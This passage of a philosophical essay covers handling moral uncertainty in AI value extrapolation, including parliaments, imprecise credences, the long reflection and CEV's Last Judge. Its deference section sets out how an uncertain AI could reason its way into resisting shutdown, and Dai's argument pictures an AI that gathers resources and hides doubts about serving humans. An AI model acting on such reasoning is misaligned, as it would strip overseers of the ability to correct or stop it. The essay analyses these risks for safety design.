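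However, the result can depend on which acts the AI includes. Suppose it adds an act D that scores −50 on T1 and 0 on T2. Nobody would choose D, since B is better on both views. But D widens the spread of T1's scores. The AI divides by that spread, so the differences between the other acts on T1 shrink, and Tomas switches to C. The AI can avoid this by measuring the spread over all possible acts instead of those on offer. Somebody then has to decide how much each part of that set should count, and people with different moral views may disagree about that too.

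Sepielli objects more generally to imposing a scale from outside. Ted Lockhart defended an earlier method, which equalizes the best and worst scores on every view, as a way of treating moral theories fairly. Sepielli replies that theories can't be treated fairly or unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree that a scale shouldn't be imposed where theories are really comparable, and give theories equal influence only where they aren't. Equalizing comparable theories would hide differences that matter. For example, someone who comes to believe that animals count, and not only humans, should think that more is at stake in a world with 100 humans and 800 animals than they did before, and equalizing the two views can remove that difference.

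In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) takes the scores from the person instead of the theory. Maya would ask how much she would want each act, supposing that T1 were true, and then the same for T2. All the scores then express one person's desires, so they are on one scale. This suits extrapolated volition, which is about what people want. It also makes the AI's choice depend on how much people care about morality. Maya might fight hard for T1 if it were true but feel only mild regret about violating T2 if that were true. T2 would then have little influence, however likely she thinks it is. The AI would no longer have to compare scores across moral views, but it would still have to compare Maya's desires with Tomas's.

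### Letting the views bargain

The parliamentary model avoids some of these comparisons. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the reasoner's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom (2009) proposed the model after working on the problem with Ord, and called it a metaphor that was still somewhat under-determined. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, and favor a version with proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

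Maya's parliament would have 70 delegates for T1 and 30 for T2. Suppose that if they fail to agree, the AI picks a delegate at random and does what that delegate wants. This lottery gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. It is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to the T1 delegates and −0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 12 = −10.4 to the T2 delegates. B is worth 6 to the T1 delegates and 5 to the T2 delegates, and it is the only act that both groups prefer to the lottery. B is also the only such act in Tomas's parliament, where the lottery is worth −2 to the T1 delegates and −0.8 to the T2 delegates.

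If T2's scores are 10 times as large, the lottery is worth −104 to Maya's T2 delegates and B is worth 50, so they still prefer B. Each group of delegates compares options using only its own theory's scores, so the AI never has to convert T1's points into T2's. But the model may not determine a single result. If the delegates can also agree on lotteries, the T1 delegates might demand a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B. With T2's original scores, that is worth 7.2 to the T1 delegates and −2.5 to the T2 delegates, and both groups would still be better off than if the talks failed. How far the T2 delegates would have to give in depends on bargaining rules that the designer has to supply.

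The fallback lottery is also a weakness, because it gives the most bargaining power to whoever would do the others the most harm if chosen. Cederborg's example of the 1% who want to create hell for everyone else illustrates this flaw. Yudkowsky accepts the objection in a note on Arbital, and adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

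A milder version of the same problem could arise in Maya's parliament if an act E scored 9 on T1 and −10 on T2. The T2 delegates would prefer E to the lottery, but only because the lottery would probably give them A. If the AI did nothing when the talks failed, and doing nothing scored 0 on both views, they would refuse E and both groups would still accept B. Inaction is therefore a safer fallback in this example. But it could give too much power to delegates who would be happy for the AI to do nothing, because they could block every proposal without losing anything.

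Maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't reward threats, because it involves no bargaining, but it does need a defensible common scale for comparing moral theories. A moral parliament needs a defensible fallback for when bargaining fails. When both methods choose the same act under several reasonable scales and fallbacks, as they might for a ban on creating miserable lives, the AI has a much better basis for acting than either method provides alone.

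### Views that nobody believes but everybody obeys

Suppose Maya and Tomas each give a credence of 0.001 to a third view, on which C scores 100,000 and the other acts score 0. This view adds 100 points to C's expected score, so both now choose C, even though each thinks the view is almost certainly false.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss an even more extreme case. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to the absolutist view that lying is never permissible. If the lie is infinitely wrong on that view, its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, so Doug has to let the ten people die.

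Doug could accept this conclusion, but then the calculation could no longer rank his options. He should also give some credence to a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so both options have an expected value of minus infinity. He cannot easily dismiss such views by giving them zero credence, because then no evidence could change his mind. MacAskill and colleagues think that if all his intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection, he should take it more seriously. A humble reasoner is therefore especially exposed to extreme views, because humility prevents her from ruling them out.

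Their main reply is that decision theorists face the same problem when they are uncertain about ordinary facts. Someone might give a tiny credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how that person should respond. This is a fair defense of the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty, but it doesn't help a designer whose AI has to act.

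They also give a reply specific to morality. The infinity comes from assuming that saving a life matters equally on both views. Doug could instead assume that the lie matters equally on both, which would make saving lives infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. If he is unsure which comparison is right, he can divide his credence in utilitarianism between them. He should lie as long as the share he gives to the second comparison is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This gets the right answer, but the stakes are still infinite, and Doug's choice now depends on a small credence about how to compare two theories.

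If a designer tells the AI to ignore every view with a credence below some minimum, such as 1%, the result can depend on how views are divided. Maya could divide a view she holds at 2% into four versions at 0.5% each, and the AI would ignore all four. It is safer to remove each extreme view, with all its variants, and check whether the AI's choice changes. If it does, the AI should not take an irreversible step because of that view alone.

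### Uncertainty about the rule itself

Maya may be unsure whether to maximize expected choiceworthiness, use a moral parliament or follow the view she thinks most likely. If she needs a further rule to deal with that uncertainty, she can be unsure about that rule too, and so on without end.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who could be uncertain at any given level could not necessarily be uncertain at every level at once. People's minds are limited, and they soon lose track of what it would mean to doubt a rule for handling doubts about rules. Once Maya reaches a rule she doesn't doubt, perhaps because she has never considered it, she can apply it. This reply is less convincing for idealized reasoners, who might be able to think about far more levels than any human can.

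Their other point, that every theory of choice has to impose some rule on people who may not believe in it, carries over better. Even "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" is such a rule. A designer therefore has to choose one, and should say openly that the choice is their own, as with the rule for responding to disagreement. The choice may also matter less than it seems in a given case. With Maya's original scores, expected choiceworthiness, equal variance and the simple parliament all favor B, and only the rule of following her most likely view favors A.

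### Calibration without an answer key

Everything so far assumes that Maya's 0.7 is calibrated, which is much harder to check for a moral claim than for a weather forecast. Sepielli points out that fundamental moral claims are timeless, so there are no frequencies to count. The 0.7 also has to be more than a description of how confident Maya feels, because a Nazi may feel very confident and that doesn't excuse what he does. Sepielli wants moral probabilities that are independent of anybody's actual confidence, so that a person can be wrong about them.

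It is hard to say what would make the probability of a moral claim 0.7. Relative to all the facts, a true moral claim has a probability of 1 and a false one has 0. For a coin toss, people get a probability between 0 and 1 by leaving out facts they can't yet know, such as how the coin will land. But if people can discover moral truths by thinking, all of them seem equally discoverable. Sepielli suggests that some may be harder to discover than others. The problem is more pressing for extrapolation, which is supposed to remove such difficulties. If there is a moral truth and Maya is still at 0.7 after a million years of ideal reflection, we need to explain why she hasn't discovered it.

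Mathematics shows that credences about timeless truths can be calibrated. Before calculating the thousandth digit of pi, a person should give a 10% credence to its being a 7, and MacAskill and colleagues would have them pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. Somebody could check such credences over many digits, but in ethics we lack the answers needed for a similar check.

A designer can still use indirect tests:

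- **Questions with hidden answers.** The reasoners could give credences on mathematical or logical claims whose answers the designer knows, using arguments alone. Someone who is overconfident there is probably overconfident about ethics too, but success wouldn't show that the skill carries over.
- **Predictions of later views.** Maya could say how likely she is to favor creating happy lives after another thousand hours of reflection, and make similar predictions on hundreds of other questions. If these predictions are calibrated, she knows well where her reflection is going.
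- **Sources of belief.** Maya could ask where her intuitions come from and give less weight to any that would have arisen whether or not they were true.

The test scores Maya's predictions against her later opinions, so a dogmatist who never changes her mind would get a perfect score. Maya might also steer toward what she predicted, so it is better to have a separate copy of her make the predictions and to hide them from her. The test is most useful if the AI's aim is to find out what Maya would value after reflection. It is much less informative about a moral truth that she might miss every time.

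Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the reasoning behind the test of sources. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution gave people many of their values in a similar way, because those values helped our ancestors reproduce. Dale and Saad stress that such an argument doesn't have to be sound to affect how confident we should be in different moral views.

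Suppose a strong feeling that more children are a blessing doubled Maya's odds on T1. If she decides that evolution would have produced the feeling anyway, her odds drop from 7:3 to 3.5:3, and her credence from 0.7 to about 0.54. She would still choose B. It is hard to know how far to take such corrections, because an argument that discredited every evolved value would also discredit whatever standard she used to correct the others. Dale and Saad favor a parliamentary approach to AI alignment, which would at least keep the outcome from depending entirely on one disputed argument.

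### What the credence is about

Gloor thinks that Maya's uncertainty is evidence about whether there is a moral truth to find. A morally uncertain person has only a vague grasp of moral reality, and he asks how they can be confident that it exists. Some moral facts might be unknowable forever, but Gloor finds this idea unintelligible because he thinks that if we know enough about a fact to call it moral, we must have some idea of how one could establish it. He concludes that a morally uncertain person should either reject moral realism or be unsure whether it is true, with an exception for people who rely on an expert they have good reason to trust.

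This may be too strong. A person can be sure that a long calculation has an answer without any idea what it is. But that confidence comes from knowing a method that would produce the answer, and moral philosophers have no agreed method. So Gloor's argument is a good reason for Maya not to be certain that her question has an answer, even if it doesn't refute realism.

The AI's choice can depend on whether Maya's 0.7 is her overall credence in T1 or her credence in T1 assuming there is a moral truth. Suppose it is the latter, and she gives that assumption a credence of only 0.4. If there is no moral truth, she would follow her own considered values, which happen to match T2. The total weight on T1 is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. B stops being the best act when this weight falls below 0.30, so the AI should choose C. An AI that treated 0.7 as her overall credence would choose B.

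Gloor wants people to state this uncertainty more precisely by separating doubts about whether there is a moral truth from doubts about what they would value after reflection. The designer should collect both kinds of doubt.

### Whether the reasoner stays open to correction

A calibrated reasoner has a reason to accept correction while she still expects to learn something. With her original scores, Maya expects 5.7 from B. If someone could tell her which view was right, she would choose A or C accordingly and expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6. Information could therefore raise her expected score by up to 4.9 points, so she should be willing to wait for it. Once she expects no more evidence, she gains nothing by waiting. If people then tried to make the AI switch from B to A, she would expect to lose 4.7 points.

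Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument about an AI that is uncertain about its own goals. Some researchers hope that such an AI would let people shut it down, because it would believe that they know something about its proper goal that it doesn't. Suppose the AI considers three goals equally likely to be right and starts to pursue one of them. When its programmers approach the shutdown button, it concludes that this goal is wrong and that each of the other two has a 50% chance of being right. If a compromise between those two would score 40 on whichever is right, and letting people take over would score 60, the AI should accept shutdown.

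But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the correct goal, and pursue that goal itself. If it would score 90 that way, it should resist shutdown. The prospect of learning later gives it a reason to protect itself now, even before it has finished learning.

Designers can't easily solve this by making the AI believe that it can never learn which goal is right from observation. The AI was willing to defer only because it thought people's behavior was a guide to the right goal, and if their behavior is a guide, the AI can learn about the goal by watching them. If nothing could resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the remaining goals and act as if the average were its one fixed goal, so it would be no more open to correction than if it were certain.

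The danger is greatest when the AI's uncertainty doesn't cover the mistake it is making. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is unsure which color that is, and it could be perfectly calibrated about colors, but no answer would make it reconsider making paperclips.

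Moral uncertainty could still be useful, even if the argument is right. Arbital accepts that if designers could specify the starting uncertainty so that learning reliably led to the right values, they could let the AI learn and trust the result. An AI that knew it had much left to learn would also have reason to be careful in the meantime. But nobody knows how to write such a specification, so designers want to be able to correct the AI in case theirs is wrong.

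So Maya can be sincerely willing to change her mind if a new argument appears, and still see no point in keeping the AI's options open, because she doesn't expect one. Reserving some credence for ideas she hasn't thought of would help, but only while she believes that waiting might reveal them. Arbital suggests that an AI might need some belief that its own reasoning about its goals will go wrong even after accounting for every warning, but offers no way to construct one. Until someone finds a way, the designer should make the ability to stop or correct the AI a separate requirement, which the AI may not trade away for a higher expected score.

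### Judgment and fixed limits in Claude's constitution

The AI company Anthropic faces moral uncertainty in systems that people use today. In January 2026 it published a new constitution setting out how its Claude models should behave. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Announcing the new version, Anthropic wrote that its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". It wants Claude to show skill and judgment in real decisions, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

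This aim concerns character and judgment, so it is closer to the psychologists' idea of wisdom than to a formula for expected choiceworthiness. An agent with good judgment doesn't have to put every moral view on one numerical scale, and it may recognize that something has gone wrong when a view with a tiny credence is about to outweigh all the others. But how it weighs them is harder to check. With Maya's table, anyone can recalculate the totals and see that a factor of 10 changed the result. To find out how a model makes such tradeoffs, a tester would have to vary the stakes and wording of a dilemma many times and see when the model's choice changes.

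The new constitution also has hard constraints, and Fortune gives the example of a ban on giving meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. These constraints rule out acts before any weighing begins. If one ruled out C in the galaxy example, Maya and Tomas would still end up with B after multiplying T2's scores by 10, and the third view's 100,000 points would make no difference. But hard constraints protect only against acts the designer thought to prohibit, and the AI still has to weigh moral views against each other when choosing among the rest.

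## Suspending judgment and deciding when to stop

To act on Maya's credence, an AI needs a common scale for rival moral views, and it has to rely on a number she may have no good grounds for. It could instead let her suspend judgment, considering the question about happy lives without taking a side, and limit itself to acts that don't depend on her answer. This avoids false precision. But the AI still has to do something in the meantime, and somebody has to decide when the inquiry has gone on long enough.

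### Keeping a question open

Sextus Empiricus, a Pyrrhonian skeptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, gave the fullest ancient account of suspending judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* describes the Pyrrhonian's skill as finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument, which leads to suspension of judgment and eventually to tranquillity.

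Sextus described skeptics as people who are still investigating. Dogmatists, he wrote, think they have found the truth, and some members of Plato's Academy say that nobody can find it. He added that people who admit they don't know the answer can consistently keep looking for it, while people who think they already know it can't.

In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) builds on these passages and argues that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. In her weak sense of "inquiring", the person has the question on their agenda, aims to answer it, and is at least minimally sensitive to information that bears on it. A detective can therefore suspend judgment about who committed a crime even when not actively investigating it. The account explains why someone with poor evidence would suspend judgment instead of merely having no belief, because having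 the goal of answering a question makes them more likely to answer it.

McGrath objects in *Being Neutral* that people sometimes suspend inquiry as well as judgment. They may expect to make no progress with the present evidence, and plan to return to the question next year. Friedman (2024) replies in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* by comparing suspending judgment to curiosity, which can last for years without prompting any action.

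On McGrath's own account, suspending judgment means putting it off until some condition holds. A patient with suspicious spots on their skin might wait for a definitive test result, and someone comparing insurance plans at midnight might wait until morning. Someone who decides not to answer and doesn't plan to return to the question is only refraining from judgment. This account suits a designer better because it includes a condition for ending the suspension. If Maya says she is suspending judgment, the AI should ask her what would end it. Asking this also helps detect evasion, as in McGrath's example of a politician who suspends judgment on climate change to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes.

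### Why suspension is not a credence of 0.5

A person can have a middling credence without suspending judgment, and can suspend judgment without having a middling credence, although some philosophers treat the two as the same. Maya can be exactly 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads and have nothing further to find out before the toss. She can also suspend judgment among ten candidates for how happy a life must be before adding it makes the world better. She can't have a credence of 0.5 in each, because the ten credences would add up to 5.

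Maya only needs to understand a question to suspend judgment about it, and she may not know all the possible answers. Friedman points out that somebody who has never heard of sulfur can suspend judgment about what the Earth's core is made of, although they can't have any attitude to the claim that it is made of sulfur. Maya could likewise suspend judgment about which view of population ethics is right before she learns that critical-level views exist. She couldn't yet have a credence that such a view is right, because a credence is an attitude to a particular claim.

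A single number also doesn't distinguish a known chance from an unknown one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities explains both. They seem to be avoiding bets whose chances they don't know. Giving blue a probability of 1/3 would hide this difference, because red has the same probability and its chance is known.

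### The objection that a suspender cannot act

Ancient critics objected that a person who suspends judgment on everything has no reason to choose one thing over another. They argued that the skeptic would end up "staying fixed like some vegetable", a phrase that Sextus reports and Grgić quotes in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*.

Sextus replied that skeptics follow appearances and everyday practice instead of doctrine, as Grgić explains in *Skepticism and Everyday Life*. A hungry skeptic eats without a theory that food is good, and a skeptic who has learned a trade can practice it.

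This reply works fairly well for people because they can rely on bodily needs and customs when theory doesn't settle what to do. An AI has no hunger, and somebody would have to choose which customs it follows. Custom can also be unjust. A skeptic who followed the everyday practice of a slaveholding society might own slaves without believing that slavery was right. For some questions, such as how many people should live in a distant galaxy, no custom exists.

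The nearest equivalent to appearances for an extrapolation procedure is whatever the credible moral views have in common. The AI would take only actions that every credible view permits and would otherwise keep options open, much as CEV does when it can't predict what humanity would choose.

In the galaxy example, suppose a view permits an act if the act scores at least as well as doing nothing, which scores 0. Filling the galaxies (act A) scores 10 on T1 and −20 on T2, so T2 forbids it. Leaving them empty and spending everything on existing people (C) scores −10 on T1 and 12 on T2, so T1 forbids it. Settling a few galaxies (B) scores 6 on T1 and 5 on T2, so both views permit it. Under this rule, a gain on one view can't outweigh a loss on the other, so the AI doesn't need to compare the size of T1's points with T2's. It would need to if it maximized expected choiceworthiness, because a large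 enough gain on one view could then outweigh any loss on the other.

The rule becomes more restrictive as the AI considers more views. Suppose a third view is that people should leave other galaxies wild. This rules out B, so the AI has to wait. Waiting preserves the main choice, because the AI can still settle a galaxy later, whereas undoing a settlement would mean removing the people. But a fourth view might forbid waiting while people who need help are dying. No act would then pass, and the AI would need a further rule, such as choosing the act whose harm it could most easily undo. The designer also has to specify when a view is credible. If the test is a minimum credence, the result will depend on how finely Maya divides her views.

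### Credences that cover a range

Imprecise credences are a formal way to suspend judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a reasoner's set of credence functions to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that choosing a single number could be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence doesn't support one.

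Suppose Maya's credences in T1 range from 0.2 to 0.9. The AI can also choose act D, which settles a single galaxy, gives some help to existing people and saves the rest of the AI's resources. D scores 3 on T1 and 6 on T2.

| Act | Expected score if her credence in T1 is 0.2 | Expected score if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −14.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| C | 7.6 | −7.8 |
| D | 5.4 | 3.3 |

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing in such cases:

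- Maximality rules out an act only if some other act has a higher expected score on every credence in the set. As Anthony DiGiovanni (2024) explains in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a person may choose any act to which they don't prefer another. It permits all four acts.
- E-admissibility permits an act only if it is best on at least one credence in the set. It permits A, B and C but not D, because C beats D at credences up to 0.25 and B beats it at higher ones.
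- Γ-maximin chooses the act with the best worst case, which is B, at 5.2.
- Γ-maximax chooses the act with the best best case, which is C, at 7.6.

If Maya's range were only 0.4 to 0.8, B would be best throughout, and her imprecision would not affect her choice. With the wider range, her ranking of the acts is incomplete, which is different from ranking some of them as equally good. Someone with a precise credence of about 0.615 would give A and C the same expected score, so one extra point for A would make it better than C. Maya would remain undecided between them after the same improvement, because some of her credences would still favor C by a wide margin.

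The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that imprecise credences are supposed to represent such conflicts. This defends imprecise credences well as a description of Maya's state of mind, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do. A designer could use maximality to remove any act that is worse than a particular alternative on every credence, then have the AI choose the remaining act that closes off the fewest options, which here is probably D. E-admissibility would have removed D because it isn't best on any credence. But the scores leave out the value of being able to choose later, so D may still be a sensible way to wait.

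Choices that are each permitted can also add up to a bad result. Elga imagines offering someone two bets, one after the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the first bet loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. If the person's credence in heads covers everything from 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so maximality lets them refuse either one. But if they refuse both, they give up a guaranteed profit of 5. Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise, though he later acknowledged that some rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets. An AI that considered galaxy projects one at a time could make the same mistake, so it should compare whole plans.

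### Suspending judgment as a civilization

Supporters of the "long reflection" want humanity to put off its largest decisions. People would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters, then spend a long time working out what is of value before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested centuries or more in 2020, and MacAskill had mentioned perhaps a million years. The economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes these estimates and calls the proposal "a spectacularly bad idea" in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*.

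Some of this dispute is about values. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the criticism, observes that Hanson doesn't aim for a future that is good by present human standards, which is the purpose of reflecting first. But people who want such a future can also doubt that a long pause would help bring it about. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

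Ord answered some of the criticism in a discussion of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He says that he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and never proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would take the radical steps that turned out to be safe enough. Ord would ideally allow thousands of years for the reflection, and has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions before losing an appreciable fraction of the future. He would rather not give the reflection a formal structure, because philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without one and because one could trap people in a mistake.

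Dai objects that people's own faults are a bigger problem than lack of time. People overestimate their competence in philosophy and strategy, compete for status while discussing morality, and fall for flattery and plausible-sounding arguments. A long reflection could therefore go wrong, or collective overconfidence could lead people to end it too early. Dai wants a "long self-correction" in which people first repair these faults, and expects that it will take a long time and might fail. Ord regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but he would make humanity safe before it reflects, while Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until most of the correction is complete.

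Extrapolation avoids some of these difficulties by simulating the reflection, so the outside world may not have to wait long. But simulated people don't get feedback from real experience. One commenter on Dai's essay imagines a high school student who is sure she values being a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. A simulation would reveal this only if it accurately represented the work, and nobody has experienced a galaxy full of happy people, so a simulation of one couldn't be checked against experience. The commenter recommends proceeding gradually, starting with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty.

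### Whether the AI should suspend judgment too

Dai also argues that a philosophically competent AI would itself be uncertain about values, so it couldn't be sure that it should serve humans. Nobody has solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, so a competent AI should take several positions seriously. Under some of them, serving humans could be a mistake. If there is an objective morality, the AI may have to follow it even when humans want something else. If an agent's real values are what it would want after ideal reflection, the AI's real values come from its own extrapolated volition, and it can't be sure that they match any human's.

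Dai thinks that a competent human in this position should gather generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes, and solve moral philosophy before deciding how to use the resources. A competent AI should apparently do the same on its own behalf. If developers train it to be certain that it should serve humans, they may distort its reasoning. It might deny that there are moral truths because that belief fits best with loyalty, or admit uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own values. It might also hide its doubts.

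The argument holds only if the AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. One reader replied that developers could separate these functions. Some systems would do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as agents. Others would plan on behalf of people or institutions and could draw on the research, and simple tools would follow instructions. The reader was not sure that this would remove the conflict, which could return when a planning system uses the research. If a research system concluded that people's instructions were wrong, the planning system would have to follow that conclusion, ignore it or ask someone. With separate systems, a designer can at least require the planning system to ask, so that people see the conflict and decide what to do.

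The instruction to "preserve options" is incomplete. An AI that gathers resources to keep its own options open takes options away from people, and it might resist shutdown for the same reason. The designer should specify that the AI must preserve humanity's options, including the option to stop the AI.

### When to stop inquiring

Suspending judgment forever about whether to settle the galaxies has the same practical result as deciding to leave them empty. Temporary suspension avoids this by setting a condition or a date for ending the inquiry. To decide when to stop, the AI can compare the benefits of another period of inquiry with the harms of further delay. It can't make certainty the condition, because Maya may never reach it.

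Suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Maya has a 0.70 chance of being right if the AI acts now. Another period of reflection would raise this to 0.80 but reduce the decision's value by 5%, and a second period would raise the chance only to 0.82.

| Decision | Value of acting now | Value of waiting one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | Wait |
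| From 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.779 | Act |
| From 0.70 to 0.80, when the AI can later correct 80% of errors | 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.94 | 0.95 × (0.80 + 0.8 × 0.20) = 0.912 | Act |

With the same gain and cost, the AI should wait only if it could correct less than about 55% of its errors. Making a decision reversible can therefore be more worthwhile than making it slightly more likely to be right.

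Waiting can raise Maya's chance of being right from 0.70 to 0.80, even though her present credence must equal the average of her later ones, because she may change her choice. Suppose her credence that an act is right is 0.70, and she expects an 80% chance that it will rise to 0.8125 and a 20% chance that it will fall to 0.25. Her average credence is still 0.70. But if it falls to 0.25, she will switch to the opposite choice and have a 75% chance of being right. Her overall chance of being right is therefore 0.8 × 0.8125 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.80. If nothing she could learn would change her choice, waiting has no value, even if the inquiry is interesting.

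The calculation rests on several assumptions that may fail:

- **The question has a right answer.** If Maya's values are under-defined, more reflection can't make her more likely to be right. She has to make a choice, which fits Gloor's view that open-minded reflection must grow more conservative as it nears its end.
- **A mistake is worth 0.** If it is worth −1 instead, acting at 0.80 is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and waiting for 0.82 is worth 0.95 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.608, so the AI should wait once more.
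- **Looking one period ahead is enough.** If a third period would raise the chance from 0.82 to 0.95, then waiting for two periods from 0.80 is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, and stopping would be a mistake.
- **Corrections are free and complete.** In practice they may come late or restore only part of the loss, and the people who benefit from an error may resist them.
- **The estimates are reliable.** Someone who enjoys the inquiry may always expect the next period to bring a breakthrough.

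Limiting the number of waiting periods guards against overoptimistic estimates. If Maya has a 0.70 chance of being right now, and each period of waiting reduces the value of being right by 5%, she should never plan to wait more than six periods. Even if she were sure to be right after seven, the result would be worth only 0.95⁷, or about 0.698, which is less than the 0.70 she can expect from deciding now.

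The harm from delay may be the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on the moral views in dispute. If happy lives matter equally wherever and whenever they occur, waiting a century does almost no harm, since the galaxies will still be there. But most people alive today could die during that century, which matters far more on a view that counts only people who already exist. The AI should therefore apply the stopping rule separately to each decision. For example, it could give medical aid now and decide what to do with the galaxies later.

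### Scheduled re-extrapolation

An AI can close a question for now and still allow people to reopen it. The simplest way is to repeat the extrapolation at fixed intervals, such as every 50 years, using whatever people have learned since.

One danger is that the first decision will determine the later ones. Suppose the AI fills the nearby galaxies with a trillion happy people and then reviews that decision by extrapolating everyone alive. The newcomers will outnumber today's 8 billion people by 125 to 1, and most of them will presumably be glad to exist. The review would then confirm the original decision whether or not it was right. The AI should put off any step that would change who takes part in the review, or at least also repeat the extrapolation from the original population.

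The results can also drift. Suppose each review compares its result only with the previous one and accepts any change of up to 0.05 in the weight Maya gives to happy lives. Ten reviews could take her from 0.7 to 0.2 without anyone noticing a large change. Comparing each result with the first one would reveal the shift. A large shift should prompt an investigation but shouldn't be rejected automatically, because real moral progress may also consist of many small steps.

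Reviews can also cause endless delay. People may not start a project that takes longer than 50 years if the next review could cancel it, and officials can postpone every difficult decision to the next review. The designer can reduce these delays by requiring a new reason to reopen a question between reviews, and by stating in advance which projects a review can't cancel halfway.

### CEV's power to rewrite itself

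Yudkowsky would let people's extrapolated volitions replace CEV's initial procedure with another extrapolation procedure, a legislature or a constitution. If the extrapolated people did not want their volitions used at all, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down.

Setting the threshold for replacing the initial design too high would cause delay, which is why Yudkowsky withdrew his rules about compromise from that design. Too low a threshold could cause early lock-in, because the first successor might remove the power to rewrite. Yudkowsky warns that rules often have a "one-way aspect", since they are harder to remove from a system than to add. A designer could require every successor to keep some way of being replaced, but that requirement would itself be a permanent rule that the designer had chosen.

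A chain of successors can also drift, even if each one approves the next. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind this as long as people end up in a good place to live. But if the purpose is to find out what Maya wants, it matters whether another starting definition would have given a different answer. The designer should try several starting definitions before running any of them for real, and consider only what their successors have in common to be well supported.

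### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted on it and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital explains that looking and not looking are both risky. If the ancient Greeks had built an extrapolating AI and looked at its output, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them into overriding it. If they had refused to look, a bug could have turned their world into paperclips. Limiting the judge to one bit reduces the temptation to rewrite the result. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

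The judge may cause endless delay by rejecting good outcomes. Yudkowsky expects that something about even a very good future will horrify people today, just as someone from 1800 might recoil from America in 2000. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and suggests choosing a tolerant, broad-minded judge. Such a judge will be less likely to reject a good future because it is strange, but may also be slower to recognize a bad one.

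Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* considers a judge who is also an extrapolated person, and describes several failures that lead to early lock-in. A programming error might stop the veto from working. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure their goal for the AI is right. Even careful people might disable it after several refusals if they think it is malfunctioning and fear that a rival is about to launch something worse. Repeated attempts are dangerous even if nobody disables the veto. If a judge wrongly approves a bad outcome one time in ten, and the errors are independent, the judge has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten bad proposals.

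An extrapolated judge can also end up unlike the person who was supposed to provide the protection. Cederborg imagines a procedure that tries to extrapolate a man named Steve but rests on a mistake about what a human mind is. The resulting being knows that it doesn't come from a human, feels that it has no right to interfere with human decisions, and so approves everything. Steve doesn't understand the problem, so he doesn't object either. Requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that produced it can make things worse, because this favors beings who approve of any procedure that leads to them.

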